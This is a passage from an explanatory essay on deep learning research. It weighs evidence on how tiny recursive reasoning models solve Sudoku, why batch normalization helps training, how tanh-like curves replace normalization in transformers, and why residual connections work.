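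Nor did TRM drop everything hierarchical. It still has two states that change at different speeds, and merging them cost 15.5 points. Jolicoeur-Martineau's explanation is that a single state has to store the answer and the working memory in the same place. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, found a way to make one state work. Each number in their state is a running average,

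s ← (1 − a)·s + a·(new output),

with the rate a ranging from 1, which keeps only the latest output, to 1/49, which changes very slowly. The model reads its answer from the slower half. It averaged 91.2 percent on Sudoku-Extreme over two seeds. TRM, retrained with nearly the same recipe, reached 88.3 at its best point in training, but its accuracy then fell, and its two runs finished at 70.0 and 84.6 percent.

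In their ablations, the model with every rate set to 1 solved over 99 percent of its training puzzles but only 55.0 percent of new ones. A single rate of 1/7 raised accuracy on new puzzles to 81.9 percent, and spreading the rates out added the other 9 points. Glass and colleagues argue that the slow state makes it harder for the network to memorize its training puzzles. Working at several speeds does help on Sudoku, as Wang and colleagues had proposed, but apparently because it reduces overfitting rather than because it separates planning from detailed work.

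### Reasoning or guessing

Wang and colleagues looked at HRM's intermediate answers and saw something like a search, with the model trying possibilities and backtracking. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, followed individual Sudokus through the passes and disagreed. Averaged over many puzzles, the loss falls smoothly from pass to pass, as it would if the model were gradually refining its answer. On a single hard puzzle, the loss usually stays nearly flat for many passes and then either drops to zero almost at once or never drops.

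They also found that HRM could fail on a puzzle with one empty cell. Given very easy puzzles, it kept a stable correct answer only about 75 percent of the time, and sometimes found the solution and then changed it. This contradicts the assumption behind the gradient shortcut, that the state stops changing once the answer is right. On hard puzzles, the state could instead settle on a wrong answer. In one example that Ren and Liu mapped, nearby states all led to answers that broke more of the rules of Sudoku, so small changes to the state could not correct the answer.

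They concluded from this that HRM is closer to guessing than to reasoning. They predicted that more guesses would help and tested this in three ways.

| Method | Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|
| HRM | 54.5% |
| Easier, partly solved puzzles added to training | 59.9% |
| Votes from ten versions of the model saved during training | 64.7% |
| Votes over copies of the puzzle with the digits relabelled | 73.2% |
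| All three | 96.9% |

The easier puzzles also fixed the failures on nearly complete grids, which supports Ren and Liu's diagnosis that HRM had too little practice at keeping a correct answer. The rest of the improvement is weaker evidence that HRM guesses. Ren and Liu argue that a system that solved puzzles by reasoning would gain little from extra attempts, but voting over repeated attempts also helps language models that write out their reasoning. The voting also excludes runs in which the halting signal never indicated success, so it combines extra attempts with a way of discarding bad ones. Whether HRM guesses or reasons, the 96.9 percent result is useful because it shows that HRM can solve nearly all these puzzles from some starting point.

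### What the two modules do

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, a paper from a workshop at ICML, a large machine learning conference, contains the best evidence in favour of the hierarchy. Rodrigues and Kang (2026) first compared HRM with single-state networks of similar size on 500 Sudokus. A transformer that refined one state over 16 steps solved 51.4 percent, slightly more than HRM, while one that made a single pass solved at most 0.4 percent. The 51.4 percent came from the best of several saved versions, and the others solved between 25 and 34 percent, so the result shows that a single-state network can match HRM, but not that it does so reliably.

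They then replaced the state of one module, partway through a puzzle, with the corresponding state from a different puzzle. The table gives the effect of doing this at the fifth of the 16 passes.

| Replaced state | Change in correct Sudoku cells | Change in valid maze paths |
|---|---|---|
| H | −60.6 points | −0.8 points |
| L | −2.3 points | −43.2 points |

The two states therefore do different jobs, and an experimenter can disturb one without much affecting the other. The reversal between tasks makes it unlikely that one state is just more fragile. Rodrigues and Kang see this separation as the real value of the hierarchy, because it gives researchers two places to intervene where a flat network has one. But the jobs do not match the labels "slow planner" and "fast worker". In Sudoku, the developing solution is in H. In mazes, the developing path is mostly in L, and H becomes important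 at the final output.

They describe HRM as refining its solution step by step, which seems to conflict with Ren and Liu's sudden jumps. Part of their evidence is that freezing H early did more damage than freezing it late. Both sets of measurements can be correct, because the freezing result is an average over 1,000 puzzles, and that average will change gradually if different puzzles jump to their solutions at different passes.

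In another of their experiments, a simple linear classifier could tell from either state whether a cell broke a Sudoku rule, with about 88 percent accuracy. Yet removing the direction that the classifier relied on did no more harm than removing a random direction. A network's state can contain information that the network doesn't depend on in that form, and the same caution applies to the participation ratio in the comparison with mouse cortex.

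### Why training with refinement helps

These experiments show that training a network to refine its answers improves the answer it gives on its first pass, before any refinement, but they do not explain why. TRM behaves similarly on ARC-AGI-1. Roye-Azar and colleagues found that its answer after one recursion step was correct on 38.25 percent of the tasks, and its final answer on 40.50 percent.

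Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that reusing a small network many times reduces overfitting compared with training a larger and deeper one, but says there is no theory behind this. Another explanation, from *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator* (2025), treats the answers before and after an update as two policies, with the second improving on the first. That could explain why another update helps, but explaining a better first pass would take a further argument.

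Ge and colleagues compare the procedure to the training of diffusion models, image generators that learn to recover a clean picture from noisy versions of it. Each pass in HRM starts from a half-finished state and learns to go straight to the final answer, so the same weights are trained on each puzzle at many stages of completion. This might also improve the first pass. Ren and Liu added training on partly solved puzzles, which raised accuracy by 5.4 points, but they kept the loop, so their result doesn't show whether such training could replace it. A more direct test would train a network without the loop on artificially half-finished answers. If the diffusion comparison is right, its single pass should recover much of the 15 points that ARC Prize measured.

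## Batch normalization and the networks that do without it

Batch normalization was the first modern normalization layer. In 2018, researchers tested the original explanation for why it works with the kind of intervention that was missing for HRM, and the results counted against that explanation. Researchers proposed two competing explanations to replace it. Since 2025, researchers have also trained transformers without normalization layers, and their results are relevant to all three explanations.

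Batch normalization acts separately on each unit of a layer, meaning each number that the layer outputs. If x₁ to x_m are the unit's activations for the m examples in a training batch, the layer computes

x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε), and then yᵢ = γ·x̂ᵢ + β,

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of those m activations, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are learned numbers that set a new spread and centre.

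Suppose eight images give a unit the activations 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, so the normalized values are −1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0, 0, 1 and 2. If earlier layers made every activation ten times larger, the normalized values would stay the same. With γ = 2 and β = 5, the layer would return the original numbers, so normalization does not limit what the network can represent. But it makes each image's normalized value depend on the other images in the batch. If the last activation were 17 instead of 9, the seventh image's normalized value would drop from 1 to 0.23, although that image had not changed. After training, the layer uses fixed values of μ and σ, so this dependence disappears.

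### Internal covariate shift

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) added batch normalization to one of the best image classifiers of the time. The modified network matched the original's accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps.

Ioffe and Szegedy argued that because every training step changes the earlier layers of a network, each later layer has to keep adapting to a changing distribution of inputs. They called this change *internal covariate shift*. For example, some networks use the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that is nearly flat for large inputs. If the shift pushes activations into the flat parts, the gradient almost vanishes and learning could slow down. Fixing the mean and variance of the activations should prevent this.

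The term "internal covariate shift" borrows from statistics, where covariate shift means that a model meets data distributed differently from its training data. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, calls the term a misnomer because drift during training is very different from covariate shift. The definition's vagueness, which Lipton and Steinhardt criticized, was a more serious problem. It didn't specify which features of the distribution had to stay fixed, or how much movement would slow training. Ioffe and Szegedy controlled the mean and variance of each unit and acknowledged that the joint distribution of the units could still change. If a critic found that the joint distribution was moving, a defender could reply that only means and variances mattered, or could say the opposite if the means were moving.

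In a 2017 speech accepting a prize at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Ali Rahimi compared modern deep learning to alchemy and used internal covariate shift as a central example. According to the textbook, this original motivation for batch normalization seems to be wrong, but it deserves no more criticism than the thousands of equally vague claims published every year.

Ioffe and Szegedy also wrote that normalized networks tolerated much higher learning rates, depended less on the scale of their weights, and overfitted less. The first two benefits became the basis of later explanations.

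### Putting the shift back

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, made the claim precise enough to test. They trained VGG, a simple image network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. With batch normalization, the network trained much faster and reached 83 percent accuracy on new images, compared with 80 percent without it. When they plotted the activations of individual units during training, the distributions were only marginally more stable in the normalized network.

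They then added random noise to every activation after each normalization layer. The noise had a nonzero mean, and they redrew its mean and spread at every training step, so the distribution of each unit's output kept changing. If batch normalization helped by keeping these distributions stable, the noise should have removed the benefit. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the ordinary normalized one and much better than the network without normalization, even though its activations were less stable than those of the unnormalized network. The noise was strong enough to matter, because the unnormalized network failed to train at all when they added the same amount to it.

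A defender of the original explanation can reply that this noise is not internal covariate shift. Ioffe and Szegedy defined the shift as an effect of changing weights, and so does *An Internal Covariate Shift Bounding Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which still treats it as a problem to solve. Changing weights can push a layer's inputs in one direction over many steps. The added noise had no consistent direction, because its settings were drawn from the same distribution at every step, and a layer could learn to work with the average. Perhaps layers can tolerate this kind of noise but not a sustained drift. The control supports both sides, since it also shows that normalization protects a network against unstable inputs. The experiment does refute the simplest version of the claim, that the gain depends on keeping each layer's input mean and variance steady from one step to the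 next.

The second test answers much of this reply because it uses real weight updates and no added noise. Santurkar and colleagues compared two gradients for each layer i:

G = ∇L(W₁, …, Wᵢ₋₁, Wᵢ, …, W_k) and G′ = ∇L(W₁′, …, Wᵢ₋₁′, Wᵢ, …, W_k).

G and G′ are both gradients of the loss L with respect to layer i's own weights Wᵢ, on the same batch. G′ uses the earlier layers' weights after their next update, marked by primes. ‖G − G′‖ measures how much that update changes layer i's gradient. If batch normalization reduces the shift, G and G′ should be closer together in normalized networks.

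G and G′ were often further apart with normalization. The clearest case was a 25-layer network without nonlinear functions, which Santurkar and colleagues trained on the whole dataset at once to remove the randomness of batches. G and G′ were almost identical throughout training in the network without normalization but almost uncorrelated in the normalized network, even though the normalized network trained far better.

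This test also has gaps. It covers a single step, so it could miss slow drift, and its result depends on how far the earlier layers move in that step. It also measures change in a layer's gradient, whereas Ioffe and Szegedy were concerned with the distribution of the layer's inputs. Using the gradient seems reasonable, because during training a layer's inputs affect its updates only through its gradient. Anyone who still believes the original explanation would need to identify another kind of shift, show that normalization reduces it, and show that the gain depends on that reduction.

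### A smoother loss surface

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization helps by smoothing the loss surface. On a smooth surface, the loss and its gradient change slowly as the weights move, so the gradient computed at the start of a step stays accurate over a longer step.

They measured this along the path of training, which is more informative than a plot of the surface. At each step, they moved different distances in the direction of the gradient and recorded how the loss and the gradient changed. Without normalization, the loss varied widely, especially early in training, and the gradient changed nearly 100 times as much as it did with normalization.

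They supported the measurements with a theorem about the gradient with respect to a unit's activations y before normalization:

‖∇L̂‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) · ( ‖∇L‖² − ⟨1, ∇L⟩²/m − ⟨∇L, ŷ⟩²/m ).

Here L̂ is the loss with the normalization layer, L is the loss without it, m is the batch size and ŷ holds the normalized activations. The two subtracted terms are the parts of the gradient that would shift all the activations by the same amount or scale them all by the same factor. The next normalization would undo both changes, so those parts have no effect. The factor γ²/σ² shrinks the gradient further if the activations vary a lot. For the batch of eight images above, σ = 2, so with γ = 1 the factor is one quarter. If σ were 0.5, the factor would be 4, and the bound would allow a steeper loss surface than without the layer.

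The theorem covers one normalization layer placed after one fully connected layer, at a single moment in training, with γ and β held constant. Real networks contain many normalization layers and learn γ and β. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, for which the paper gives only a worst-case bound. A smoother surface also does not guarantee that training will end at a lower loss. The theorem shows that the smoothing is a plausible consequence of the formula, but evidence that the smoothing causes the gain has to come from experiments.

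The best such evidence comes from Santurkar and colleagues, who replaced the standard deviation in batch normalization's formula with other measures of size, such as the average absolute value or the largest value. Activations shifted more with these versions than in an unnormalized network, but the networks trained about as well as with batch normalization, and in the linear network one version did better. All the versions also smoothed the loss surface. These results suggest that the benefit doesn't depend on stable distributions and could come from smoothness. But every version also kept activations from growing too large, so the benefit could come from that instead, or from something else the versions share.

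### Learning rates

Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Batch Normalization*, thought that batch normalization helps mainly by allowing higher learning rates. Their 110-layer image network trained well on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.1 with batch normalization. Without it, they had to reduce the rate to 0.0001, training took about 2,400 passes through the data instead of 165, and the final accuracy was lower.

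Bjorck and colleagues then trained the normalized network at a learning rate of 0.0001, the same as the unnormalized network. Its accuracy on new images was no better than the unnormalized network's. At 0.003, its accuracy was between this result and the one at its original, higher rate. These results are averages over five runs. Most comparisons of the two networks don't match learning rates in this way, and the results suggest that most of the gain depends on the higher rates that normalization allows. Bjorck and colleagues argue that higher rates improve accuracy on new data, as well as speed, because they make each step noisier, which keeps training out of narrow minima of the loss. They did not test this explanation as directly.

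Bjorck and colleagues argue that batch normalization permits high learning rates because it resets the scale of activations at every layer. In an unnormalized network, one large update can make activations grow from layer to layer until the output explodes. They observed such updates and found activations in the later layers that were orders of magnitude larger than in the earlier ones. When they refreshed μ and σ only on every other batch, the network could no longer use high learning rates, as their explanation implies.

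In another experiment, they kept only one normalization layer, at the end of the network. This allowed learning rates up to 0.03 and achieved about two thirds of the gain in accuracy. The result is also evidence against the internal covariate shift explanation, because a single layer at the end doesn't stabilize the inputs of the hundred or so layers before it.

The smoothness and learning-rate explanations are compatible, because a smoother loss surface allows a higher learning rate. Near a minimum, the loss along any direction is roughly a parabola with curvature λ. A training step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is greater than 2, the distance grows with every step and training diverges. The limit on the learning rate is therefore 2/λ, which is higher when the curvature is lower.

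In *Mean-Field Analysis of Batch Normalization*, Wei, Stokes and Schwab (2019) calculated a standard estimate of the largest curvature for wide networks with random weights, and found that batch normalization reduces it as long as γ is below about 3. They used this result to predict the highest learning rate at which normalized networks would train, and their experiments supported the prediction. However, the theory describes networks whose weights are still random, and assumes that its results roughly hold during training.

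Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, found that a high learning rate itself leads training to a flatter region, even if the architecture does nothing to flatten the surface. They trained a small image network without normalization. The largest curvature it reached was 211 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 26 at a rate of 0.1. The corresponding limits, 2/η, are 200 and 20. Curvature seems to rise during training and stop near the limit, because training cannot stay in a region that is too steep for its step size.

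They then tested whether batch normalization smooths the loss surface at low learning rates. They measured how strongly gradients vary between examples, which tends to track curvature early in training. This variation peaked at 12.05 in a normalized network with a learning rate of 0.001, and at 3.30 in an unnormalized network with a rate of 0.01. They concluded that the smoothing usually credited to batch normalization appears only when the learning rate is large. The comparison does not isolate the effect of normalization, because the two rates differ by a factor of ten. A related measure, of how evenly the variation is spread over different directions, also slightly favoured the normalized network. But the conclusion fits Bjorck and colleagues' result that normalization brings no gain at low rates. It also affects how to interpret the smoothness measurements of Santurkar and colleagues,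 whose standard learning rate for VGG was 0.1.

Learning rate can't fully explain the smoothing, because some of it is present before training starts. Bjorck and colleagues found initial gradients almost 100 times smaller in their normalized network. Jastrzębski and colleagues' normalized network, however, started in a relatively steep region. Their network was far shallower, and the initial benefit may depend on depth, since activations have more layers to grow through in a deeper network. The explanation that fits most of these results is that batch normalization keeps activations from growing too large, which makes high learning rates possible, and that high rates then keep training in smooth regions.

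### Replacing normalization with a curve

Transformers generally use *layer normalization*. It applies the same formula as batch normalization, but calculates the mean and variance over all the activations of a single token, so the calculation doesn't use other tokens or examples. A simpler version, RMS normalization, doesn't subtract the mean.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, plotted the outputs of trained layer normalizations against their inputs. For any one token the points lie on a straight line, but tokens with larger activations have flatter lines. Together, the lines often formed an S-shaped curve in the deeper layers. About 99 percent of the points were in the nearly straight middle, and the curve squashed the few extreme values. They therefore replaced every normalization layer with

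DyT(x) = γ·tanh(αx) + β,

where tanh is an S-shaped function that ranges from −1 to 1 and α is one learned number per layer. They named it Dynamic Tanh. It calculates no means or variances.

In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) searched for a better curve and chose Derf, which uses erf(αx + s). Here erf is a slightly different S-shaped function, related to the normal distribution, and s is a learned shift. The table gives selected results from the two papers.

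| Network and measure | Normalization | Dynamic Tanh | Derf |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, image classification accuracy | 82.3% | 82.5% | 82.8% |
| ViT-Large, same test | 83.1% | 83.6% | 83.8% |
| DiT-XL, error score for generated images (lower is better) | 19.9 | 20.8 | 18.9 |
| Caduceus, DNA classification accuracy | 86.9% | 86.9% | 87.3% |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters, loss on new text | 2.94 | 2.97 | 2.94 |
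| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters, training loss | 1.59 | 1.60 | – |
| LLaMA, 70 billion parameters, training loss | 1.45 | 1.45 | – |
| ResNet-50, image classification accuracy | 76.2% | 68.9% | – |

The networks in every row but the last originally used layer or RMS normalization. Most of the replacements worked with the original training settings, but for the language models, Zhu and colleagues had to tune the starting value of α for each model size. It ranged from 0.8 in the attention layers of the smallest LLaMA model to 0.2 in those of the largest, with lower values in the other layers. They also had to add a learned scale at the input, because training hardly progressed without it.

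Derf's lead over Dynamic Tanh is small. Chen and colleagues chose Derf from 16 functions because it did best on two of the image tasks in the table, so part of its lead on those tasks could be luck. Derf also did better than Dynamic Tanh on speech and DNA, which they had not used to choose it. On language, it only matched layer normalization.

Dynamic Tanh failed worst in ResNet-50, an image network that uses batch normalization, where it reduced accuracy by 7.3 points. It reduced accuracy by 1.7 points in VGG19, a larger relative of the network that Santurkar and colleagues used.

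### Why a curve can stand in for normalization

Zhu and colleagues suspect that layer normalization matters because it squashes extreme values. To test this, they removed the tanh but kept α, and training of the ViT-Base network collapsed after reaching 61.0 percent accuracy. When they replaced the tanh with a function that is linear between −1 and 1 and flat outside that range, the network reached 82.2 percent.

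Chen and colleagues varied four properties of the function separately. The function had to be roughly centred on zero, since moving it up or down by 2 made training fail, and it had to respond to small inputs. Steadily rising and steadily falling functions did equally well, and both did better than functions that rose and then fell. A strict limit on the output helped but wasn't essential, since networks trained successfully with functions that grew as slowly as a logarithm, though training diverged with x^(2/3).

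Stollenwerk (2025), in *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions*, derived the link. RMS normalization of a token with C activations can be written as

yᵢ = √C · xᵢ / √(R + xᵢ²),

where R is the sum of the squares of the token's other activations. Suppose that C is 100 and the other 99 activations all equal 1. An activation of 1 then stays at 1, an activation of 10 becomes 7.1, and an activation of 100 becomes 9.95. No activation can exceed 10, because an extreme value increases the number that normalization divides it by. If a single learned constant replaces R for all tokens, the formula turns into a fixed S-shaped curve.

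Deriving tanh requires one more approximation. The derivative of yᵢ with respect to xᵢ is (√C/‖x‖)·(1 − yᵢ²/C), where ‖x‖ is the length of the token's activation vector. Replacing ‖x‖ with a constant, 1/α, and ignoring the effect of each activation on the others gives an equation whose solution is √C·tanh(αx). In a simulation with extreme values, the first curve reproduced RMS normalization almost perfectly, while tanh had an average error of 0.33 on a scale up to 10.

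Stollenwerk trained no networks, but Chen and colleagues' search happened to include the same curve under another name. In ViT-Base it scored 82.3 percent, the same as layer normalization, compared with 82.6 for tanh and 82.8 for erf when all three had the learned shift. It matched layer normalization on one of the search's two image generators and did slightly worse on the other. The curve that most closely imitates normalization therefore performs about as well as normalization. The curves that do better resemble it less, so their advantage must come from something other than the resemblance.

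The substitutes also retain more of normalization than their formulas suggest. Zhu and colleagues found that α stays close to one divided by the standard deviation of the layer's inputs throughout training. The network learns by gradient descent roughly the number that a normalization layer would have calculated, but uses the same number for every token. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) argues that Dynamic Tanh does not control how the mean and variance grow with depth. Its replacement keeps the tanh but sets the input range from each token's statistics, which restores part of what Dynamic Tanh removed.

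### Fitting the data less closely

Chen and colleagues measured how well the finished networks fitted their training data. In all ten networks they compared, normalization gave the lowest training loss, followed by Derf and then Dynamic Tanh. Derf's better scores on new data therefore come from less overfitting rather than better optimization. Chen and colleagues suggest that a fixed curve, which cannot adapt to each token, limits how closely a network can fit its training data.

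If so, the curves should help most when data are scarce and hurt when data are plentiful. Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, found this pattern in language models. In a model with 64 million parameters trained on 1 million tokens, Dynamic Tanh lowered the loss on new text by 27.3 percent, but with 118 million tokens it raised the loss by 18.8 percent. An ordinary model with heavy dropout did as badly as Dynamic Tanh on the larger dataset, which supports the idea that both restrict the model in a similar way.

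Another of Verma's interventions is harder to interpret. Increasing α steadily reduced the harm on the larger dataset, even though a larger α pushes more activations into the flat parts of the tanh for the same inputs, which should have made the restriction stronger. Verma also tried to use the share of activations in the flat parts to predict whether Dynamic Tanh would help. The rule was right 75 percent of the time on the runs used to construct it, but only 50 percent of the time on model sizes not used to construct it, which is no better than chance.

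Zhu and colleagues trained on 200 billion tokens and saw almost no harm, so the penalty does not simply grow with the amount of data. They tuned α, which may have prevented the penalty, consistent with Verma's finding that the value of α matters.

Than (2025), in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, argues that normalization itself restricts a network's sensitivity, the most that its output can change for a given change in input. Without normalization, a feedforward network's sensitivity is at most the product of the sizes of its weight matrices, and some networks reach this limit. Each normalization layer multiplies the limit by roughly 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's inputs. If σ is well above 1 in every layer, the limit falls exponentially with the number of layers. Than measured a total factor of about 10⁻²⁵ in ResNet18, an image network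 with 20 batch normalization layers, and argues that the reduction makes the loss surface smoother and reduces overfitting.

Part of that factor may simply offset large weights, because multiplying a layer's weights by ten also multiplies σ by ten and leaves the normalized output unchanged. According to Than, the product of weight sizes in ResNet18 can reach 10⁵⁰, which leaves a limit of 10²⁵ even after normalization. A limit that high barely constrains how a real network behaves. The argument would also apply to Dynamic Tanh, since the slope of tanh(αx) is never more than α, which training keeps near 1/σ. This is consistent with Dynamic Tanh's success in transformers but doesn't explain its failure in ResNet-50.

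### What a substitute proves

A working substitute shows that the original part is not necessary for the gain in the networks where researchers have tried it. Dynamic Tanh showed that transformers can train well without calculating means and variances. This result does not explain how normalization works in the networks that have it, because two different parts can produce the same gain in different ways.

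Zhu and colleagues' results also don't show that squashing activations is necessary. They tested σReparam, which limits the size of the weights and doesn't change the activations directly. It reached 82.5 percent accuracy in ViT-Base, compared with 82.3 percent for layer normalization. σReparam, the S-shaped curves and normalization all stop activations from growing out of control. Bjorck and colleagues explain batch normalization the same way, and this is the best-supported candidate for a common reason these methods work.

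Results from two older methods, which only adjust the network's starting weights, suggest the same. These methods needed much lower learning rates to avoid divergence and reached just 77.2 and 74.1 percent. Bjorck and colleagues' unnormalized network behaved similarly, but Zhu and colleagues did not report results for layer normalization at those low rates, so the learning rate may not account for the whole difference.

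Findings about batch normalization may not apply to layer normalization. The noise experiment, the gradient comparison and the matched learning rates all come from networks with batch normalization, most of them trained on small images. Batch normalization makes each example's activations depend on the rest of the batch during training, which layer normalization never does.

Layer normalization and batch normalization also treat extreme values differently. Layer normalization uses a different straight line for each token, and together those lines form the S-shaped curve that tanh imitates. A trained batch normalization layer uses the same line for every image, so it produces no such curve. Dynamic Tanh therefore squashes extreme values in ResNet-50 that the original network did not, which may be why it fails there. Zhu and colleagues instead suggest that it fails because these image networks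 have more normalization layers, one for every layer of weights, so a poor substitute affects the network in more places.

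## Residual connections and the pictures used to explain them

ResNet-50, the network in which Dynamic Tanh failed, belongs to a family of image networks built around residual connections. These connections let researchers train networks more than a hundred layers deep, but researchers have explained the benefit in several ways. Some of the explanations come with memorable pictures, which can make them look better supported than they are.

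### Deeper networks with higher training error

In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) first trained plain networks, which are just stacks of layers, on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. A plain network with 34 layers made more errors than one with 18. Overfitting could not explain this, because the deeper network also did worse on its own training data throughout training.

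In principle, the deeper network can match the shallower one by copying its 18 trained layers and using the other 16 to pass their input along unchanged. Training did not find that solution or one as good, even with three times as many steps.

He and colleagues then added a residual connection around each pair of layers. The table gives error rates on new images.

| Network | 18 layers | 34 layers |
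|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| With residual connections | 27.88% | 25.03% |

He and colleagues explained residual connections in terms of the function H(x) that a pair of layers should compute. With a residual connection, the pair only has to learn the difference, F(x) = H(x) − x. A plain pair has to reproduce its input with nonlinear layers to pass it along unchanged, while a residual pair can do this by shrinking its weights to zero. They acknowledged that the best function is unlikely to leave the input unchanged, but argued that a small departure from the input is easier to learn than a whole new function.

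They supported this by measuring how widely each layer's outputs varied. The outputs generally varied less in residual networks than in plain ones, and less still in deeper residual networks, so each layer seemed to make only a small change. But most explanations would predict smaller outputs, because a residual layer carries only a correction to the signal, while a layer in a plain network has to carry the whole signal.

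The plain network is an unusually good control, because residual connections add no parameters and almost no computation. But He and colleagues matched the two kinds of network in everything except how well they were tuned. Both started at a learning rate of 0.1, which may be too high for a deep plain network. In *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019), going from 32 to 44 layers multiplied the training loss by about 3.5 in simplified plain networks and by 1.5 in residual ones. However, the 44-layer plain network was trained at a tenth of the others' learning rate, because higher rates did not work, and for the same number of passes through the data. Some of its extra loss may therefore be due to slower learning.

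Tuning is unlikely to explain the largest differences. On CIFAR-10, a 110-layer residual network averaged 6.61 percent error over five runs, while a plain network of the same depth stayed above 60 percent. With residual connections, He and colleagues could even train a 1,202-layer network to fit the training data almost perfectly, but it did worse on new images than the 110-layer network.

Many textbooks and theses give a different reason, that gradients in a deep plain network shrink to almost nothing (or grow enormously) as they pass back through the layers. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) is a recent example. Kaiming He and colleagues had argued against this explanation in the original paper. Their plain networks used batch normalization, which keeps signals from dying out, and they checked that the gradients had healthy sizes. They suspected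 that deep plain networks learn exponentially slowly, and left the reason for later work.

### Many short paths

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), Veit, Wilber and Belongie proposed that a residual network is better understood as many shallow networks than as a single deep one. A residual network is made of modules, each consisting of a group of layers and its residual connection. A signal can go through each module's layers or around them, so a network with 3 modules has 8 paths from input to output, and one with 54 has 2⁵⁴. In a plain network, every signal has to go through every layer.

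"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" tested the comparison in its title by deleting modules one at a time from a trained 110-layer network with 54 modules. Deleting a few modules that reduce the size of the image mattered somewhat, but deleting any other module had no noticeable effect. In a 15-layer VGG network, by contrast, deleting any single layer reduced accuracy to chance. Deleting more modules from the residual network, or shuffling their order, raised the error gradually. An *ensemble*, a group of networks that vote on the answer, gets gradually worse in the same way as it loses members.

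These ablations show what a trained network depends on, not why training succeeded. The result also has a simpler explanation. If each module changes the signal only slightly, as He and colleagues' measurements suggest, deleting one should do little harm whether or not the network works like an ensemble.

Veit and colleagues measured gradients, which relate more directly to training. Over 95 percent of the network's 2⁵⁴ paths go through between 19 and 35 of its 54 modules. To measure the gradient along a single path, they sent it back through the layers of k randomly chosen modules and through the skip connections of the others. The gradient's size fell roughly exponentially as k increased. They multiplied the average size for each k by the number of paths of that length, and found that almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 modules, or 10 to 34 layers, which make up only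 0.45 percent of all paths.

A simple calculation reproduces this range. Suppose that every module reduces the gradient to a quarter of its size. Paths through k modules then contribute an amount proportional to

C(54, k) · (1/4)ᵏ,

where C(54, k) is the number of ways to choose k modules out of 54. Longer paths are more numerous up to k = 27, but each one contributes less. The total peaks at 10 or 11 modules, and paths through 5 to 17 modules supply about 98 percent of it. Adding up sizes ignores the direction of each gradient, and gradients that point in different directions partly cancel. Allowing for this would shift the balance toward even shorter paths, because cancellation removes most where there are most paths.

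Veit and colleagues also trained a new network using only 23 randomly chosen modules for each batch, so that its paths averaged 11.5 modules. Its error was 5.96 percent, not significantly different from the full network's 6.10 percent. Training can therefore do without the long paths. But every batch still had short paths, so the experiment doesn't show that they produce the gain.

"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" concluded that residual networks avoid vanishing gradients by providing short routes for the gradient. But He and colleagues had found that gradients did not vanish in their plain networks, so it was unclear what problem the short routes solved.

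### Gradients that stop agreeing

*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) proposed that in a deep plain network, the gradient for each input can be a reasonable size yet have almost nothing in common with the gradients for other inputs.

Balduzzi and colleagues studied networks that use *rectifiers*, or ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Whenever a unit switches on or off, the gradient jumps. They built small networks with random weights that turn one number into another, and calculated the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. Nearby inputs had similar gradients in networks with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the gradients looked like static. Each training step uses the average gradient over a batch, and if 256 gradients of equal size are unrelated, their average is only about one sixteenth as large. On CIFAR-10, the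 average gradient relative to the variation within a batch shrank much faster with depth in plain networks than in residual ones.

They also derived how quickly the agreement disappears with depth. Suppose each input switches on half of the units in a layer, and a quarter of the units are on for both inputs in any pair. Then at each layer, only half of the routes open to one input's gradient are also open to the other's, so the correlation between the gradients after L layers is 1/2ᴸ. At 50 layers, this is about 10⁻¹⁵.

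A residual connection adds a route that is open to every input. Each layer then multiplies the variance of the gradient by 1 + 1 = 2 and the covariance between two inputs by 1 + ½, so the correlation falls by a factor of ¾ per layer. That is slower but still exponential. Batch normalization makes the larger difference. The signal in a residual network grows as each module adds to it, and normalization scales it back down before it enters the next module. The module at depth l therefore contributes only about 1/l as much variance as the residual route, and the correlation changes by a factor of about

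(1 + 1/(2l)) / (1 + 1/l) ≈ 1 − 1/(2l).

Multiplying these factors gives a correlation that falls only as 1/√L, or about 0.14 at 50 layers. If this explanation is right, residual connections need normalization, or some other way of scaling down the modules, to have their full effect.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested the explanation by removing the proposed problem without adding residual connections. They replaced each rectifier ρ(x) with the pair ρ(x) and ρ(−x), and gave the two halves opposite starting weights, W and −W. Because

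Wρ(x) − Wρ(−x) = Wx,

the network starts out linear, and a linear network has the same gradient for every input. As soon as training changes the two halves differently, the network becomes nonlinear. They trained networks with up to 198 layers on CIFAR-10 and averaged ten runs for each. The ordinary plain network got steadily worse with depth and ended below 40 percent accuracy, the score of a purely linear model. The plain network that started out linear did about as well as a residual network.

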